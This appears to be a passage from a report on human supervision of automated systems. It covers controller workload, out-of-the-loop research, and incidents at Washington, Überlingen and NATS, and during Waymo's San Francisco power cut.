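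Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found effects of similar size in a simulation. Including waiting times cut the predicted number of aircraft by up to 67%, mainly because of loss of awareness. More automation reduces the waiting but doesn't eliminate it, since the number still fell by 36% in a highly automated system where the operator dealt only with exceptions.

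Fan-out suits drones that work independently better than it suits air traffic, where an instruction to one aircraft may create work with another. An operator could have plenty of time for each machine separately and still miss an impending conflict between two of them.

### One controller for two jobs at Washington

On 29 January 2025 a US Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided half a mile from Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The tower can staff separate positions for aeroplanes and helicopters, but that evening one controller worked both. The National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), lists workload and the combining of positions among the safety issues.

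*On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) reports that the controller was handling between 7 and 12 aircraft in the 20 minutes before the collision. Ten to 15 minutes before it, with ten aircraft, the controller felt "a little overwhelmed" and thought about asking for a second person. Then a helicopter left the airspace, and the controller did not ask. The count later rose to 12. In the last two minutes, the controller and six of the 12 aircraft exchanged 29 transmissions, about one every four seconds, and the controller also had to keep track of the other six.

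The jet's pilots had agreed to switch to a different runway. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet. The crew said they had the traffic in sight and asked to stay clear of it visually, and the controller approved. This practice, called visual separation, is one of the shortcuts that spare controllers from checking every pair of aircraft. Homendy explains that it had worked so often at the airport that controllers came to expect it to work, which made a failure harder to notice.

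About 20 seconds before the collision, after an automatic alarm, the controller asked whether the helicopter crew could see the jet and told them to pass behind it. The crew did not hear most of that instruction because someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch at the same moment. The investigators concluded that a standard safety alert, with the other aircraft's position and a clear instruction to manoeuvre, would have let either crew act at once. They also thought that asking a question took less mental effort than issuing an alert, which would explain why the overloaded controller asked one.

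Twelve aircraft form 66 pairs. Had the tower staffed both positions, one controller would have had seven aeroplanes, which form 21 pairs, and the other five helicopters, which form 10. The remaining 35 pairs, including the one that collided, each consist of an aeroplane and a helicopter, so they would have been split between the two controllers. Dividing the work would not have removed the problem, and some controllers at the tower preferred the combined position because they did not have to coordinate with a colleague. But a controller with only five helicopters to follow would have had more time to compare their paths with those of the arriving aeroplanes. The investigators said only that the helicopter "might have received" a better and earlier warning, though they were firmer that the traffic called for two controllers.

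The tower had enough people on duty to staff the combined positions separately. The decision was up to the supervisor, who told investigators that there had been no need to separate them because there was only one helicopter at a time, but there had been five at once. The supervisor had been supervising for more than two hours, and the rules on breaks for controllers did not apply to supervisors. The tower's procedures also gave controllers no guidance on when to ask for help. The investigators did not think the supervisor was fatigued, but they concluded that complacency and the long time in the position had probably reduced the supervisor's alertness. Protection against overload therefore depended on either a busy controller or a less than alert supervisor across the room noticing that the work had become too much.

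Workload was only part of the explanation. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) points to failures in airspace design, oversight and risk management by the FAA and the Army. If the helicopter route had kept its traffic well away from the runway approach, the controller would not have had to keep these two aircraft apart. Twelve aircraft is not an unusual number by itself, since some en route controllers handle more, though a tower controller works with much shorter distances and times.

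### Forty-three cars per person, until the lights went out

Waymo's driverless taxis have a much higher ratio of machines to people. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars each. The assistants do not watch the cars. When a car meets something ambiguous, it sends a question to a shared pool, and an assistant who is free and qualified replies with advice that the car may reject. Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026) reports that assistants respond within seconds on average, and that the cars resolve the vast majority of questions themselves before anyone answers. In the fan-out formula, these cars have a long neglect time and a short interaction time.

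On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes asked a human assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. The company's product director told city supervisors that most of the cars managed without much trouble early in the power cut, The Voice of San Francisco reported. By evening the cars were meeting many more dark junctions, and requests came in faster than the assistants could answer them. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo acknowledged a "concentrated spike" in requests and a backlog that added to congestion.

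More than 1,500 cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA. They delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. The backlog also kept a 911 dispatcher on hold for 53 minutes on the telephone line for emergency services, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

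Such a system can fall behind quickly. If 1,500 cars each sent one request at the same moment, and 70 assistants took 30 seconds over each, the last car would wait more than ten minutes. A shared pool of assistants works well when requests are independent, as when one car is held up by roadworks and another by a double-parked van, because busy moments in one place offset quiet ones elsewhere. The power cut caused the same problem for hundreds of cars at once, so the average of 43 cars per person is little guide to the workload on such a day.

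According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were also blocking others, so assistants might have had to free particular cars first. A system that handles each car's request separately is poorly suited to this. Stopping to wait for advice is cautious for one car on a quiet street, but it can close the streets when hundreds of cars do it at once.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's explanation largely supports that reading. The company had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, out of caution, and had not yet adapted them to a much larger fleet. The assistants were no slower than before, but the cars were sending them more questions than they could answer.

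Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It says it has also improved staffing for major incidents, though it would not tell the supervisors how many people it had added. Requesting fewer confirmations shortens the queue, but it also means fewer human checks in the conditions that led Waymo to introduce them. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day without incident. That is encouraging, but people confirmed some of those crossings, so the total does not show how safely the cars would have crossed without confirmation.

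Air traffic planners would respond to such a surge by holding flights on the ground. Waymo paused its service and sent cars back to their depots in waves, but only after the streets had clogged. Pausing new trips as soon as the queue began to grow would have kept the human check and put fewer cars in the way of the ambulances.

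## Can a person who only monitors take over when automation fails?

People who monitor a task instead of doing it lose track of what is happening and become less ready to act, which psychologists call the out-of-the-loop problem. Experiments mostly confirm that this makes them slower and less reliable at taking over. The experiments do not show that taking over is impossible, and the larger ones tested students. A Waymo car can stop and wait for help, even if it blocks a junction, but controllers who supervised automated separation would have to take over while the aircraft kept moving.

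### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic account of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), with examples mainly from process plants. She describes designers who regard operators as unreliable and automate as much as they can. The operators keep the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the automation and take over if it fails.

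Monitoring automation does not maintain the skills needed to take over from it. Experienced operators change a plant's output smoothly, with few adjustments, while novices overshoot and correct, so the output swings around the target. Someone who has monitored automation for years may have become a novice again, and when the output swings, they cannot easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own clumsy adjustment. Yet handling a failure usually requires unusual actions, and therefore more skill than normal operation.

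Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They also learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the process. This consists more of predictions and decisions already made than of raw readings. For example, a controller knows that one aircraft must descend soon and that another needs no more attention. Manual plant operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. Erzberger's design for automated separation would normally leave controllers 10 to 20 minutes of conflict-free traffic after a failure, which might not be enough. Controllers relieve one another faster than that today, but they have the outgoing controller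 to explain the traffic, which software that has just failed cannot do.

Bainbridge cited experiments by Norman Mackworth as evidence that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Alarms can alert operators to problems, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators write down readings does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. And if a computer decides faster than a person and considers more factors, the person cannot check each decision as the computer makes it and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

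Some processes avoid the problem. A plant that can stop with little loss should shut itself down, and a failure that leaves only seconds needs an automatic response, such as the one TCAS provides when a collision threatens. The argument is strongest for systems that cannot stop but leave people a few minutes to act, such as air traffic a few minutes from a conflict.

### Experiments with students and other novices

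Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested the argument with a car-navigation task. An expert system, which is software that applies stored expert knowledge, helped people choose a route. The experiment had five levels of automation, from none to full. When the expert system failed, people who had worked with full automation were slower to decide for themselves than people who had worked with partial automation. They also had poorer situation awareness, which means noticing what is going on, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. Their understanding in particular was weaker. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from working through a problem to receiving an answer.

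Later studies of simulated air traffic found much the same. Arathi Sethumadhavan taught 72 people to use a simple simulator with four levels of automation. According to General Aviation News (2009), those with more automation were less able to detect collisions once the automation failed.

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) gave 204 students in Western Australia a sector with about eight aircraft at a time. For half the students, the software resolved conflicts by moving one aircraft up 1,000 feet. For the other half, it only highlighted aircraft that were at the same level on converging paths, and the students had to work out which pairs would come too close. Each student met 30 conflicts in 90 minutes, and the software missed the same six in both groups. The students with only highlighting resolved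 these six faster. The comparison is fair because both groups lost their help on the same conflicts, and it supports the older results.

People also have to notice that the automation has failed. *Managing System Disturbances in ATM* (Shorrock and Straeter, 2004), a review for EUROCONTROL, describes a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues in which non-pilots handled two flying tasks by hand while software monitored the engines and sometimes missed a fault. They were 60% less likely to notice the missed faults when the software's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. But when monitoring the engines was their only task, they caught faults as well with the software as without it.

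Richard Thackray and Mark Touchstone (1989) also found no sign of complacency in students whose only task was to watch a simulated radar screen for two hours. An aid that warned of conflicts failed twice, but the students detected conflicts as well as others who had no aid. So trust in reliable automation seems to do most harm when people have something else to attend to. Controllers nearly always do, because they also have to answer pilots' calls and coordinate with neighbouring sectors.

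### Experienced controllers

Students have neither professional skills to lose nor professional habits to protect them, so Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman tested experienced controllers. In a 2001 study of simulated Free Flight, in which pilots choose their own routes, controllers were worse at detecting conflicts when they only monitored the traffic than when they controlled it. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), Metzger and Parasuraman gave controllers software that detected conflicts. When the software was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. When it was inaccurate, they were better at detecting one particular conflict without it.

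This is important evidence that experience does not remove the problem, though a result about one conflict gives only a rough idea of how large the problem is. It also doesn't mean that the software made the traffic less safe overall. Suppose controllers working by hand miss 4% of conflicts. Software then flags 98% of conflicts, and the controllers resolve all of those but miss half of the remaining 2%. They are now far worse at catching conflicts unaided, yet the overall miss rate has fallen from 4% to 1%. The calculation is not reassuring if the software fails on many conflicts at once, or mainly on the hardest ones.

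Controllers can struggle after a failure even if they were fully active beforehand. Shorrock and Straeter describe a study by Low and Donohoe (2001), who simulated radar failures in two London sectors and tracked controllers' eye movements. When the callsigns and heights disappeared from the screen, the controllers searched it more slowly. They concentrated on the areas around Heathrow and Gatwick and paid little or no attention elsewhere. When the whole radar picture disappeared, they kept scanning the blank screen for a while in much the same pattern. Their knowledge of where the aircraft were became less accurate as the failure went on. Passive monitoring cannot explain these difficulties, so an experiment on automation failure needs a comparison group that was working by hand.

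In *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, Borghini, Latrach and colleagues (2026) measured brain activity in 20 professional controllers at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse and analysed the data from 17. The controllers handled more than 15 aircraft, on average, and up to three conflicts at once. They worked for eight minutes with extensive automation, eight with tools like today's, and eight with the automation back but faulty. Its faults included marking some conflicts as being dealt with when it had not resolved them.

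The researchers used electrical activity at the scalp to estimate each controller's workload, attention, stress, vigilance and effort every second. They then calculated how much the recent history of each state helped to predict the others. The five states had more of these predictive links when controllers performed well than when they performed badly.

The measure of performance was an odd one, though. An expert rated each controller from 1 to 5, and controllers rated themselves on the same scale in a window that popped up every minute. The score was

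performance = (expert's rating / controller's own rating) × (1 / time taken to answer).

If two controllers answered equally fast, one whom the expert rated 3 but who rated themselves 2 would score 1.5 times as high as one with a 5 from both. The score does not directly count missed conflicts or include takeover time. All the controllers went through the phases in the same order, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the differences between phases. The study suggests that brain measurements might one day help identify a controller who is struggling, but it neither confirms nor weakens the finding that passive monitoring slows takeover.

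Other recent work treats the problem as real but more varied than a simple loss of attention. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, a 2026 review, lists slower responses when automation handles routine tasks, lapses in quiet periods, and poorer thinking in busy ones. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, also from 2026, uses people's eye movements during a supervisory task to distinguish disengagement from reduced vigilance. If the distinction holds for controllers, a device that detects drowsiness could miss someone who is wide awake but thinking about something else.

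### When to step in

A controller who notices a problem must still decide whether to act on it. Under Free Flight, crews would largely have kept their aircraft apart, and controllers would have stepped in only for exceptions. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), pointed out that a predicted conflict is not yet an exception, because the crews may be dealing with it. The controller therefore has to judge whether the crews will resolve the conflict themselves.

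To study this judgement, they brought together four working controllers with almost 14 years' experience on average, an airline pilot and a flight dispatcher. The group learned the proposed rules and worked through invented incidents together, with still pictures of a radar screen and no hard time limit.

In one incident, two streams of traffic were crossing when an aircraft lost its radio and stopped reporting its altitude. It had just announced a climb from its last known level of 33,000 feet. Nobody knew how high it would go, or whether it would land at the nearest suitable airport or carry on to its home base. The group considered several responses and found a problem with each:

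- They could take control of all the incoming aircraft and space them five miles apart. One participant expected "a mad scramble", and another thought the spacing might be twice what was needed.
- They could have every crew announce each manoeuvre in advance, but the messages would flood in just when the controllers were busiest.
- They could take control of only the leading aircraft. The ones behind would still be free to manoeuvre, and the controllers might steer aircraft into each other.
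- They could warn the traffic about the silent aircraft, but they could not say where it was going.

One controller finally asked, "Since we don't have all the parameters, do we have to do anything?" Another suggested that the crews would see the silent aircraft better on their own collision-avoidance (TCAS) displays. That was a weak fallback, because TCAS needs the other aircraft's altitude to advise a climb or descent, and this aircraft had stopped sending it.

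The controllers had to decide when to act. If they acted early, they would not know which aircraft the problem would affect, so they would have to restrict many of them. This would add to their work, delay traffic and annoy pilots who could see nothing wrong. If they waited, they would know which few aircraft to move, but they might have too little time to move them. Supervisors in newly automated steel plants had a similar problem in the 1970s. They often let a fault grow because they couldn't tell whether the automation was already correcting it.

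An alarm does not remove the dilemma, because somebody has to decide when it should sound. A sensitive alarm would interrupt controllers over conflicts that the crews were about to resolve, and a less sensitive one would alert them only when the situation was already getting worse. Experience may not help much either. When early action works, the controller never finds out whether it was necessary. Dekker and Woods suspected that controllers would gradually wait longer until a close call frightened them into acting early again.

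The study describes the dilemma well but does not measure it. It involved one small group new to the rules and recorded no reaction times or error rates. Dekker and Woods also argued, without testing it, that training could not remove the dilemma. Still, four experienced controllers failed to agree on a response with as much time as they wanted, and time pressure would be unlikely to make agreement easier.

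### What staff told EUROCONTROL

For their review, Shorrock and Straeter also interviewed 31 people at four European centres about handling technical failures. They excluded one interview, with a military controller. The other 30 interviewees included controllers, engineers and managers, and 29 of them worked at three of the centres.

Serious failures were rare, because duplicate equipment usually took over before controllers noticed anything. Some staff thought this had a drawback, as Bainbridge had predicted, because controllers no longer learned to cope with failures by experiencing them. At one centre, instructors told new controllers that a total loss of radar was impossible and did not train them for it. At two centres, older controllers had learned procedural control, which separates aircraft without radar using reported positions and times, but newer ones had not. One centre gave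 controllers refresher training for emergencies on board aircraft but none for failures of their own systems.

Only two of the four centres had written procedures for system failures. The best of these were short checklists for each role, based on the centre's own list of possible faults. One centre also found it hard to release controllers for simulator training because it had just enough to fill its working positions.

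How easily staff could detect a failure depended on its type. A frozen radar picture with a yellow cross over it was unmistakable. But sometimes the system swapped the labels of two aircraft, and a controller might discover this only when the wrong aircraft seemed to follow an instruction. The report predicted that such subtle errors would make up a growing share of failures as centres used more software. When a major system did fail, staff first restricted new traffic and then worked by hand. Returning to automation could also be difficult. At one centre, controllers might have to reduce traffic again while they switched from handwritten flight strips back to electronic ones.

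The interviews show that reliable equipment can weaken an organisation's training as well as an individual's skill. They are over 20 years old and come from a few centres, so they cannot show how well prepared European controllers are now.

### Countermeasures

Intermediate automation, which helps with a task but leaves the decisions to a person, has the best experimental support. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Mica Endsley and David Kaber compared many levels of automation in an experiment with 30 participants. People recovered fastest from a failure when they had been thinking of the options, choosing one and deciding when to act, while the machine only carried out the choice. They took longest when the machine had been making the decisions. Griffiths and colleagues also found faster takeover with less automation. They cite a meta-analysis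 by Onnasch and colleagues, in which more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload but worsened awareness and takeover.

Intermediate automation leaves the controller with more work, which limits the traffic that one person can handle. The psychologist Christopher Wickens (1999) pointed out that if air traffic services use automation to fit in more aircraft with less space between them, controllers have less time to act when it fails, although they then need more.

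Adaptive task sharing tries to get the benefits of both by varying the amount of automation as conditions change. Parasuraman found in 1992 that people detected failures better if they took manual control at intervals. Deciding when a particular person needs a change is harder. Griffiths and colleagues asked students every three minutes about workload, fatigue, trust and engagement. Students resolved fewer of the missed conflicts after reporting more work or fatigue than usual for them. But the obvious remedy for a high workload is more automation, which slows takeover. Trust was an even less reliable guide. In this study, students with more trust than usual resolved more of the missed conflicts, whereas in the group's previous study a rise in trust had made them slower. The researchers did not adjust the automation in response to any of these answers, so they have not shown that doing so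 would help.

Two experiments give some support for manual practice, though neither studied air traffic controllers. Kessel and Wickens (1982) found that people who had first operated a system by hand were better at noticing faults when it later ran automatically, apparently because they had learned which signs to watch. But an experiment by Shiff (1983) suggests that initial training is not enough. People who had learned manual control and then supervised an automated process were slower and less efficient at bringing it back under control than people who had only ever worked by hand. Both results support Bainbridge's suggestion that operators should control the process themselves for a short period in every shift.

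Drills for specific failures are a sensible way to teach people where the backup radio is and whom to call, but their value is harder to assess, because EUROCONTROL's interviewees could offer only opinions about it. Warning professionals about the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it may do little. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka (1998) found that students made fewer errors of this kind after such a warning, but it had no significant effect on experienced pilots.

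A drill also covers only faults that somebody has thought of. For unforeseen faults, Bainbridge recommended teaching operators general strategies, and noted the irony of training them to follow instructions and then relying on them for intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) goes further and argues that variation in how people work is an asset, and that few of the usual safety measures would succeed without it. If so, a good drill should sometimes present a fault that the checklist does not cover.

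Changes to the display have had mixed results. Indramani Singh and colleagues (1997) moved an automated task from the edge of the screen to the centre, and people still missed its failures. Dekker and Woods proposed a more ambitious display that would show when the software was having increasing difficulty, so that the controller could start investigating before an alarm sounded. Such a display might have warned the crew of the China Airlines 747 in time. It would not help with a fault the software cannot detect, such as a pair of swapped labels.

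### Failures too rare to simulate

In the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, the software failed on one conflict in five, or about once every 15 minutes. An air traffic service would never accept such software, and a controller using software fit for service might go years without seeing it fail. People who have just seen several failures are likely to be more watchful than that controller, so laboratory results may understate how often professionals would miss a real failure. But professionals know far more about traffic than students do, so the results could instead overstate how often they would miss one, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

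Researchers could make failures rarer, but they would then need many participants, because each can be surprised only about once. Suppose 17 controllers, the number that Borghini and colleagues analysed, each met one unexpected failure and all of them caught it. Even if controllers in general missed 16% of such failures, a group of 17 would catch every one about one time in 20. An experiment of that size could reveal a serious weakness, but it could not show that controllers were dependable enough for a system in which a single miss might cause a collision.

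Simulations are also too short to show the slow loss of skill that worried Bainbridge. The Australian students had practised manual control for half an hour shortly before the automation took over. In 2004, Shorrock and Straeter found little or no objective evidence from the field that long use of automation had weakened controllers' manual skills, partly because controllers did not yet have much automation. The best chance to collect that evidence will be if a system such as ARGOS enters service. The centre could test its controllers' manual skills before the change and every year after it, using traffic they had not seen before.

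## Can operators contain faults that spread through a network?

Operators can often keep a technical fault from causing an accident, but they seldom stop the fault from spreading. When they prevent an accident, it is usually because they can cut traffic in time or because the aircraft were already on safe paths. In the takeover experiments, one person dealt with one faulty program, whereas a fault in a network may begin in a telephone exchange or a distant data centre, where the operator cannot see it.

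### Zurich, 1 July 2002

A Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo jet flying from Bergamo to Brussels collided at night over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on both planes. Germany had delegated control of this airspace to the Swiss company Skyguide, which ran it from Zurich. The German accident investigators (BFU) reconstructed the night almost to the second in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). The times below are local.

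Two controllers began the night shift. At about 23:15 one of them went to rest in a lounge out of earshot, as controllers there had done on quiet nights for years with management's knowledge. Technicians had just started changing the boundaries of the centre's sectors. To do this, they put the radar into a fallback mode, which still showed the traffic but no longer displayed conflict warnings. In this mode the controller had to keep aircraft 7 nautical miles apart instead of 5.

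The technicians also wanted to switch off the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. The remaining controller refused at first, then agreed when a departing system manager promised that the lines would be back in about 15 minutes and said a backup was available. The backup was faulty. A technical expert and a second system manager were on duty and could have helped, but nobody had told the controller why they were there.

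Then a delayed Airbus needed guidance into Friedrichshafen. This took a second workstation with its own radio frequency, so the controller rolled a chair back and forth between the two. The controller also tried seven times to telephone Friedrichshafen on the faulty line. Meanwhile the other two aircraft were converging:

- **23:29:50.** The Boeing reaches 36,000 feet, as the controller has allowed.
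- **23:30:11.** The Tupolev's crew report at the same level, about 64 nautical miles away on a crossing course. The controller does not notice the conflict.
- **23:33:24.** A conflict alarm goes off at the German centre in Karlsruhe. Controllers there try 11 times to telephone Zurich and cannot get through.
- **23:33:49.** This is the last moment at which an ordinary descent would preserve the required separation.
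- **23:34:42.** TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic.
- **23:34:49.** The Zurich controller has now seen the conflict and tells the Tupolev to descend quickly. The message takes almost eight seconds.
- **23:34:56.** As the message ends, TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's pilots have just begun to descend.
- **23:35:03.** The controller repeats the order, then tells the crew that the other aircraft is on their right. It is on their left.
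- **23:35:19.** The Boeing's crew report that they are descending on TCAS's instruction. The Airbus is calling on the other frequency, and the controller does not hear them.
- **23:35:32.** The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet.

In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official duties on that flight pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The instructor in command answered, "He is guiding us down." The Boeing's captain, alone at the controls while the copilot was in the lavatory, began to follow TCAS within about two seconds. The Zurich controller saw the Tupolev start to descend, thought the problem was solved and turned back to the Airbus.

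Johnson's (2004) *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report* reconstructs the timeline from the viewpoints of the two crews and the controller. The table similarly applies Grote's three conditions of control to each party, and adds the controllers in Karlsruhe.

| Who and when | Transparency | Predictability | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich controller, 23:30 to 23:34 | Radar showed both aircraft, but no warning appeared | Did not foresee the conflict | Ample, since one routine instruction would have been enough |
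| Karlsruhe controllers, from 23:33 | Good | Good | No working line to Zurich, and rules against instructing its aircraft without coordination |
| Tupolev crew, from 23:34:56 | Saw the Boeing's lights but could not judge its height, and had two opposite orders | Apparently did not expect the Boeing to descend | Full control of their own aircraft |
| Boeing crew, from 23:34:56 | Could have heard the order to the Tupolev on the shared frequency | Could not know which order the Tupolev would follow | Full control of their own aircraft only |
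| Zurich controller, from 23:35:03 | Did not know what TCAS had ordered | Expected the Boeing to stay level | Had a radio and authority, but was busy with the Airbus |

The Karlsruhe controllers understood the danger while there was still time for an ordinary descent, but they could do nothing. The Zurich lines were restored by 23:34:37, but three more calls from Karlsruhe then rang unanswered, probably because nobody had told the Zurich controller that the telephones were working.

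Traffic was light, and the BFU thought that one controller could generally have handled three aircraft safely. But this controller could not do so from two workstations while trying to get a telephone number, with no colleague to notice what had been missed.

### Two safeguards that worked against each other

Either safeguard alone would probably have prevented the collision. EUROCONTROL's simulations showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS. The investigators concluded that the controller's late order would have been enough if TCAS had not also directed the Boeing to descend.

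BFU named two immediate causes, the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's decision to keep descending against TCAS. It also identified inadequate staffing and contradictory rules as underlying causes. ICAO's procedures let pilots use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. The Tupolev's manual described visual lookout and obedience to controllers as the most important means of avoiding a collision. It also prohibited any manoeuvre against a TCAS instruction, so a crew could find support for following either the controller or TCAS.

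Weyer sees a deeper conflict between air traffic control, where someone who can see all the traffic directs it centrally, and TCAS, which lets aircraft work out among themselves how to avoid a collision. In Weyer's view, aviation can rely on either one, but not both at once. Automation had also left the pilots with a harder decision than before, because TCAS told them whether to climb or descend and they had a few seconds to decide whether to trust it.

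Weyer writes that TCAS had issued its climb and descent instructions before the controller intervened, and that the pilot flying the Tupolev wanted to follow TCAS. The recordings show that the controller spoke first and that the objections came from the copilot. The error matters to the argument because the crew were already obeying the controller when TCAS issued a conflicting instruction, which makes their choice easier to understand.

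ICAO responded by keeping both systems but giving TCAS priority over controllers. In November 2003 it amended its procedures to require pilots to follow a TCAS instruction immediately, even if it contradicts a controller's order, and never to manoeuvre the opposite way. Its rules already barred controllers from interfering once a crew had reported a TCAS manoeuvre. Control therefore passes from the controller to TCAS at a definite moment. This is a good answer to Weyer's claim that the two cannot coexist, at least where crews know the rule and have practised it.

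It does not solve another problem Weyer identified, the lack of an automatic link to tell the controller what TCAS has ordered. Over Überlingen, the Boeing's crew reported their TCAS instruction 23 seconds after it was issued, and the controller missed the report. To help, a link would have had to be fast. Zurich's radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, so a message carried with it could have appeared at 23:35:00 at the earliest, three seconds before the controller repeated the order to descend.

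Engineers changed TCAS too. Weyer could not explain why it had not reversed its instructions when both aircraft descended. According to BFU, the installed version could reverse them only if, among other conditions, the aircraft had already swapped vertical positions by more than 100 feet, and these two were descending almost together. A modification that engineers had developed before the accident would have reversed the instructions in time to avoid the collision, provided the Boeing's crew obeyed. European rules did not require airliners to have a version with better reversal logic until December 2015.

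Skyguide accepted criticism that it had not properly run its controller training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. Only one controller was in the control room, and cockpit rules could not have changed that.

### The flight plan that stopped two computers

At 08:32 on 28 August 2023, a public holiday, a NATS computer received a flight plan that an airline had filed correctly for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Less than a minute later, NATS could no longer process any flight plan automatically. *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel appointed by the CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, explains how this happened.

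A flight plan lists waypoints, which are named positions along the route. EUROCONTROL had converted the plan to a standard European format and added more waypoints, as it normally does. NATS's software then had to find where the flight would enter and leave British airspace. It found the entry point and looked for an exit point that also appeared in the airline's original plan. It rejected the first two candidates because they did not. The third was Deauville in France, whose code, DVL, did appear in the original plan, but there it stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software therefore placed the flight's exit from British airspace long before its entry.

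The software treated this as a critical error and disconnected itself so that it could not send corrupt data to controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan, ran the same code and also disconnected. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds. The two computers had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, which would have protected against a fire or a hardware failure but not against an error in the software they shared. Erzberger's proposal for automated separation avoids this weakness because its two ground programs share no code.

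NATS had foreseen the problem of duplicate waypoint names and asked for software that could handle it, but the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, left out the necessary logic. Later tests showed that the 2018 version had a separate check that would have sent this flight plan to a person and continued processing the others. The supplier rewrote the software in 2021 without that check, and NATS had never known about the check.

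### Four hours to find one message

The engineers' difficulty came from the connection between two systems that were each working as their designers intended. A separate computer passed incoming plans to the software and kept each one in a queue until it received confirmation. It never received confirmation for the Los Angeles plan, so that plan stayed at the front of the queue. Whenever the engineers restored the connection, the computer sent the same plan again and the software stopped again.

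An engineer on site tried restarting the software at 08:59. A specialist, on call at home because of the holiday, could not fix it remotely and reached the centre at 11:47. The team contacted a design expert a few minutes later, and the supplier joined a call at 12:39, more than four hours after the failure. The supplier's engineers knew how the two systems worked together and estimated that they took less than half an hour to find the solution, which was to move one message out of the queue. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27.

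NATS's engineers had enough influence to carry out the repair as soon as they knew what to do, but the system was not transparent to them. CAA also found that the documentation did not clearly show how the systems connected and that no single person was in charge of the incident. NATS's investigation had concluded that keeping an up-to-date map of all its systems was "effectively impossible". If so, sending a specialist to the site sooner would have saved time, but perhaps not as much as calling the supplier sooner.

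### Keeping traffic safe by refusing it

Controllers had radar and radio throughout. Their system also held about four hours of processed flight data, which grew less accurate as aircraft changed speed, level or route. Staff could enter around 60 flight plans an hour by hand, compared with the 700 to 800 that the software handled at a typical busy time. They therefore concentrated on updating the data for flights already in the air, and NATS asked EUROCONTROL to hold other flights on the ground.

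The first limit, at 11:00, was 360 flights an hour for all British airspace. It fell to 60 at about 12:30 and to 30 at 13:00. NATS began to ease the restrictions at 15:24 and lifted the last of them by 18:03. Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result of the failure.

The 2023 NATS failure affected roughly 700,000 passengers, according to Aviation News Online's *UK CAA publishes 2023 NATS failure interim report*. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled, 95,000 were delayed by more than three hours and another 300,000 had shorter delays. The CAA put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

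NATS estimated that handling 80% of the software's capacity by hand would take about 200 extra staff during the busiest seven months, at £10.75 million a year. One failure on the scale of August 2023 cost as much as seven to nine years of the extra staffing. NATS also expected so much typing to introduce dangerous errors, and the panel agreed that the expense was not justified.

Setting aside a single faulty flight plan would be much less disruptive, and the panel thought the design should have allowed for something like this. NATS replied that the software could not determine whether one plan or many were faulty, so stopping was the safest choice. This is a fair point about the first error, but a program could set one plan aside, alert an engineer and stop only if more errors followed.

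### Ninety seconds near Newark

Stopping departures works when operators have hours to act. Controllers in Philadelphia, who guide aircraft to and from Newark airport near New York, had almost no time on 28 April 2025. The FAA had moved this work from Long Island the previous summer, but the radar data still reached Philadelphia from New York over telecommunications lines. When the lines failed, the controllers could not see aircraft on radar or talk to their pilots for up to about 90 seconds. US transportation secretary Sean Duffy said the backup line had not taken over. The radar screens went dark again for about 90 seconds early on 9 May.

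No aircraft collided. An aircraft flying at 250 knots covers just over 6 nautical miles in 90 seconds, about twice the usual minimum separation near an airport, so the distance between two aircraft when the screens went dark was not enough to keep them safe if their paths converged. The aircraft depended on the instructions they already had, their crews' judgement and TCAS. This strongly supports NATS's technique of making every instruction safe on its own.

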